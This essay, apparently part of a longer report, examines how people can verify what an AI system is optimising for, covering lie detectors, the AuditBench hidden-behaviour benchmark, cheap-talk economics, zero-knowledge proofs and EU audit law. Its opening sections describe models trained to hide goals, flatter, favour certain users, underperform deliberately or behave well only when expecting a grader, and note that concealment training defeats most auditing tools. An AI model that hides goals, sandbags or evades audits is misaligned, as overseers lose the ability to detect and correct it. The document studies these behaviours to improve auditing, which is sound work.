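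Denials are hard to interpret too, because a model can sincerely deny an objective that it can't report. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B is unreliable at introspection. The replica and the main AuditBench models are based on it, so newer models might describe themselves more accurately.

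Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One believes its user is female and uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when asked about the user's gender. The researchers tested lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words. The detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were merely told to lie.

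A program that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues also think developers could probably train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even if it were honest. Neither honesty training nor a perfect lie detector would expose that goal.

### What auditors have that users lack

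AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much special access helps. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattery, seeking emotional attachment and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examines each model 16 times with each set of tools and ends every attempt with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeds if any guess is right.

With only chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many openings, which the target completes as plain text outside the usual user-and-assistant format. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with the introspection adapter in their own test, so its lead over the best earlier tool may be very small.

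An ordinary user would probably do worse than 35.5%. The investigator knew there was something to find, and the benchmark's scoring identified the correct guess, whereas someone with ten theories about a real assistant would have to choose between them. The investigator did reliably find flattery, attachment-seeking and self-promotion through chat, because these behaviours appear in ordinary answers.

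Access to a model's internals can help an investigator identify rarer behaviours. One model criticized proposed AI regulations, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts through chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which patterns were active inside the network, because it could ask about the patterns related to AI governance and regulation. But most tools made the investigator less successful when models had been trained on demonstrations of a behaviour and then given the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. These cases may be more realistic, since commercial training usually rewards examples of behaviour and seldom describes a hidden goal in documents.

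Shenoy and colleagues report that specialist investigators and ten detection methods also failed to reliably identify deliberately underperforming models in an audit by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Training data can make a hidden behaviour much easier to find. Another AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write messages as a user, the messages included claims to work at Anthropic, because the model's training conversations had contained such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the training method used to instil it. Anyone with the training conversations could have searched them for "Anthropic",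 but a user who didn't claim to work there would have seen only balanced feedback.

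## Ways to check a stated goal

A travel company that earns commission has a reason to call its assistant impartial whether or not it is. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they require no sacrifice, don't bind the speaker, and can't be verified. Cheap talk can still convey some information, depending on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

### How much a bare statement can convey

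*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows a number that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose an assistant knows how good a hotel is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The traveller wants to estimate the score correctly. The company wants the estimate to be a few points too high, and this difference is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the traveller's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

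If travellers believed exact scores, the company would inflate them all, so travellers would stop believing them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the company reveals only a range that contains the score. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases, along with the traveller's typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Company's bias | What the message can reveal | Typical error |
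|---|---|---|
| None | The exact score | 0 points |
| 5 points | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 | 12.6 points |
| 10 points | 0–30 or 30–100 | 17.6 points |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 28.9 points |

Suppose the company has a bias of 10 points. A traveller estimates a score of 15 after hearing "below 30" and 65 after hearing "above 30". If a hotel scores 29, the company wants the traveller to estimate 39, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "below 30". If a hotel scores 31, the company wants an estimate of 41, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully reports "above 30".

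Another equilibrium always exists, in which the traveller ignores every message and the company has no reason to send an informative one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof that the equilibria with ranges exist, but the theorem is correct and the paper gives a new proof.

Statements about objectives are usually closer to the bottom row. A feed's provider benefits if users believe that the feed maximizes satisfaction, even if it actually maximizes minutes of use.

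### When lying is costly or claims are verifiable

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), the sender bears a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. When the cost is very high, senders stay close to the truth. When it is moderate, they exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. Even then, senders with the best news can't fully distinguish themselves, because those with slightly worse news also make the highest claims, such as "We put our users first."

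Users can learn more from verifiable claims. Suppose companies can stay silent but can't lie, and users know that every company could prove its satisfaction figures. The company with the best figures publishes them. Users then think less of the silent companies, so the next best gains by publishing too, and this continues until users can infer that a silent company has the worst figures. Kartik traces this line of research to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The argument fails if users don't notice the silence, or if an honest company can't prove what it says.

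### Testing choices where objectives disagree

One way to verify a stated goal is to test whether the system's choices fit it. Brown and colleagues define a robot as aligned with a person, within a tolerance ε, if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

V\*(s) is the most reward the person could expect from situation s, and V(s) is the reward they can expect from the robot. Both use the person's own reward function. Because many reward functions produce equally good behaviour, a tester can establish that the robot is aligned without identifying its exact reward function.

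A hypothetical feed shows why a short test can be enough. A user thinks one point of satisfaction is worth three minutes of viewing. In the feed's score, a point equals r minutes, and the tester doesn't know r.

| Choice between two videos | What the user prefers | The feed agrees if |
|---|---|---|
| 5 extra minutes or 2 extra points | The points, worth 6 minutes | r is above 2.5 |
| 4 extra minutes or 1 extra point | The minutes, since the point is worth 3 | r is below 4 |

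If no other pair of videos sets a tighter limit on r, a feed that passes both tests will agree with the user about every pair, so the tester can skip the thousands of other comparisons.

Brown and colleagues prove that an exact guarantee is possible if the robot acts rationally on its reward function and that function is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward function also uses. The tester must also be able to ask for more than single actions, such as the robot's weights or its preferences between whole routes. Actions alone give no exact guarantee, since a robot that acts well in a situation today might act differently in the same situation tomorrow.

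They also prove that two questions are enough to check a rational robot in an infinite family of environments that share the same situations and rewards. The tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, and nobody has such access to a commercial assistant.

The assumption about shared features matters most when incentives are hidden. If the feed's score also includes advertising income, users won't discover this from the two questions about minutes and points. A provider that knows the questions could also tune its system to pass them.

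A traveller can run a crude version of this test by asking an assistant to compare two hotels that differ only in their chain. Users of a video feed would need the company's cooperation to run it, because they can't choose which videos the system ranks against each other or see its predictions.

### Scoring partial agreement

A pass or fail hides how closely two sets of preferences agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several possible courses of events, and a program ranks the same ones by the reward they would earn. The coefficient is:

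(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing therefore earns 4 on average:

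0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The reward function ranks this drive above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tested the coefficient by choosing which of two reward functions better matched an expert's preferences in a small game about finding food and water. They made the better choice 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart. The expert's preferences were a ranking that the researchers generated from the game's own measure of success, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with a real person's less consistent preferences.

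These participants chose the better objective only 65% of the time, even though they had a complete and truthful formula for each one. This suggests that users may misjudge a system's goal even when it is fully disclosed. Users with no technical training would probably find such a formula even less helpful.

A high coefficient can also hide a serious disagreement. Twelve courses of events make 66 pairs. If the rankings disagree about only one pair, the coefficient is 64 ÷ 66, or 0.97, even if that disagreement is about whether to risk a crash. Users should see the disputed pairs as well as the score. Users of a feed could rank a dozen of their own past evenings on it and compare their ranking with the feed's, but only the company could calculate the feed's ranking, so users would have to trust its arithmetic.

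### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can let outsiders verify a system's calculations instead of trusting them. Outsiders who read Twitter's published ranking code couldn't confirm that Twitter was running it, and they didn't have the trained models that predict people's reactions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that Twitter couldn't release those models.

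Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, proposed using zero-knowledge proofs. These let a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Twitter publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its ranking model that would change if anyone altered the model.
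2. For a particular user and tweet, Twitter produces a proof that the model with this fingerprint gave the tweet its score.
3. The user's computer checks the proof. This took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.
4. A user who suspects that Twitter is burying a tweet asks for a proof of that tweet's score and compares it with the scores of tweets in the timeline.

The proof covers the ranking model but not the other parts of the system, including the step that selects which tweets to rank.

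Producing the proof is slow, though checking it is fast. In September 2023, Kang wrote that a proof for Twitter's model took six hours, which was too slow in practice. The largest model that *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) could handle with less than a terabyte of memory was a reduced version of GPT-2, an early language model. Companies using that system must also reveal a model's architecture, though not its trained parameters. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) produced proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system.

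*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, a proof of one pass over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, took nearly 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The review also lists a much faster result reported by a vendor, Attestable, of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, a chat assistant could prove its answers several times faster than people read them.

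Other methods save time by giving up some secrecy or requiring some trust. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), preparing a proof took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system on a 7-billion-parameter model. But the new proof was much larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and included some of the model's parameters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run on secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that certifies which model the auditors tested and under what conditions. Users must then trust the chip's manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, and sampling or secure hardware when there are too many outputs to prove each one.

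None of these proofs shows that the model serves its users. A feed that keeps people up until two in the morning could attach a valid proof to every video. If the company also published its scoring formula, users could confirm that it gave predicted satisfaction twice the weight of predicted minutes, but they still wouldn't know whether the number labelled "satisfaction" predicted how satisfied people would be. ForkLog reports that an Ethereum co-founder proposed zero-knowledge proofs for the ranking on X (formerly Twitter). Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, supported the idea but also asked X to disclose its "optimization targets", which a proof of the ranking would not reveal.

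A proof reveals more about a system's objective when it covers an audit instead of a single output. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) had a model's owner prove how it trained the model, answer an auditor's question about it, and prove that the answer was correct. They tried this on a small film recommender with 6,040 users. Checking whether the system ranked a film suspiciously low cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1 point, which required about 25 times as many samples.

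A counterfactual audit trains a recommender twice under different conditions and compares the results. An auditor could use this method to compare a feed trained on viewing time with one trained on ratings, which would show how the choice of objective changes people's recommendations. One such audit cost $8,456, but that was for a small system, and auditing a commercial feed would cost far more.

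*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a trained language model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For models with over a billion parameters, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. However, a good score on a stated measure doesn't prove that the measure was the model's only objective. An assistant could earn high ratings for its travel advice and still favour a sponsor whenever two hotels were almost equally good.

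### Audits backed by law

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would not publish, such as the metric engineers use to decide whether to keep a change. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether a platform meets its duties to describe its recommender's main parameters and offer a version without profiling, so they can compare what the company tells users with what its system does. Platforms must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information.

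The European Commission can order a platform to explain its algorithms and give access to them, and it can appoint outside experts to help. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, and up to 1% for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

In Kartik's terms, these fines are a cost of lying. A false description pays if

gain from the lie > chance of detection × fine

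If a platform expects to gain €200 million from misdescribing its feed and risks a fine of €2 billion, it profits on average by lying unless the chance of detection is at least 10%. A large fine is therefore a weak deterrent if auditors have almost no chance of finding the truth. The law bars audit fees that depend on the result, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to look too hard.

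The EU's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models behind chat assistants to keep technical documentation that includes what the model "is designed to optimise for". Users would want to know almost exactly this, but developers have to show it only to regulators, on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

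An AI system's documentation describes the intended objective, which may not be the one the model learned. Checking whether they match takes an investigation like Anthropic's blind audit, in which teams searched a model for a planted objective without being told what it was. A platform can also pass its audit under the Digital Services Act while pursuing an objective its users would reject, because the Act doesn't forbid a feed from maximizing viewing time.

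Users can't order an inspection, but they can read the published audits and complain to their national regulator. Neither helps someone who has to choose a hotel tonight, though many similar complaints may help the regulator decide what to inspect.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

Some developers publish much longer descriptions of what they want their models to do, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style advice because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions don't cover.

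Relying on general values rather than specific rules may produce better behaviour, but it makes the document harder to test. Anyone could identify a violation of a rule against praising routine questions from one answer, but sensible people could disagree about whether the same answer shows care. Like a wide range in the hotel example, a general value is compatible with many different objectives.

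A published specification gives users a standard to hold the developer to. Without one, a user who dislikes an answer can't tell whether the model has failed or is doing what its developer wanted. Someone with the document can quote the relevant passage, and a journalist can ask the developer to explain why the model's answer differs from it.

OpenAI already had a Model Spec when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so publishing a specification doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Developers need to test the model against the document each time the training changes.

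Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of relevant conversations. The chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a system's wrong objective shows up in 5% of independent tests, the chance of missing it is still 36% after 20 tests but less than 1% after 100. A patient user might manage 20 tests, but an organization with automated access could run thousands.

Even thousands of tests can mislead if the model behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. A developer could check for this with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3, which tests whether copies of the model with different beliefs about the grader all follow the specification. Users can't do this because it requires training the model.

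A developer's specification also doesn't show what instructions another company adds. A travel firm can build an assistant on a model with an excellent specification and then instruct it to fill a sponsor's hotel rooms. Travellers who want to check the assistant would need to see the firm's instructions too, with proof that the firm was using them.

### Whether users need an intermediary

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that audits can rely on a trusted third party. The auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and often no organization is acceptable to both the company and its users. Their proofs address part of this problem by letting anyone check that a company answered the auditor's question correctly, without the company revealing its secrets.

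Cryptography can replace trust in an auditor's honesty more easily than trust in an auditor's judgment, because someone still has to choose the test. Users could confirm for themselves that a feed passed, but few could judge whether the test included the cases where minutes spent on the feed and satisfaction conflict. They would also rely on whoever wrote the software that checks the proof.

Users can sometimes do without an auditor by pooling what they see. The 806 people in the study by Milli and colleagues revealed a pattern in Twitter's ranking that none of them could have found alone, and the researchers didn't need the company's permission. But the participants still relied on an intermediary, because they had to trust the researchers with their timelines.

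In a workable arrangement, the company would first commit to a model and its instructions by publishing a fingerprint of both. Auditors would choose their test cases only after that, so the company couldn't tune the model to pass them. The tests would run on secure hardware or come with proofs, and the auditors would publish the results in plain language beside the fingerprint. When a traveller opened the assistant, software on their phone would check that it was still the version the auditors had tested. If auditors with different funders, such as a consumer group and a rival travel company, each chose some of the cases, the traveller wouldn't have to rely on any single auditor.
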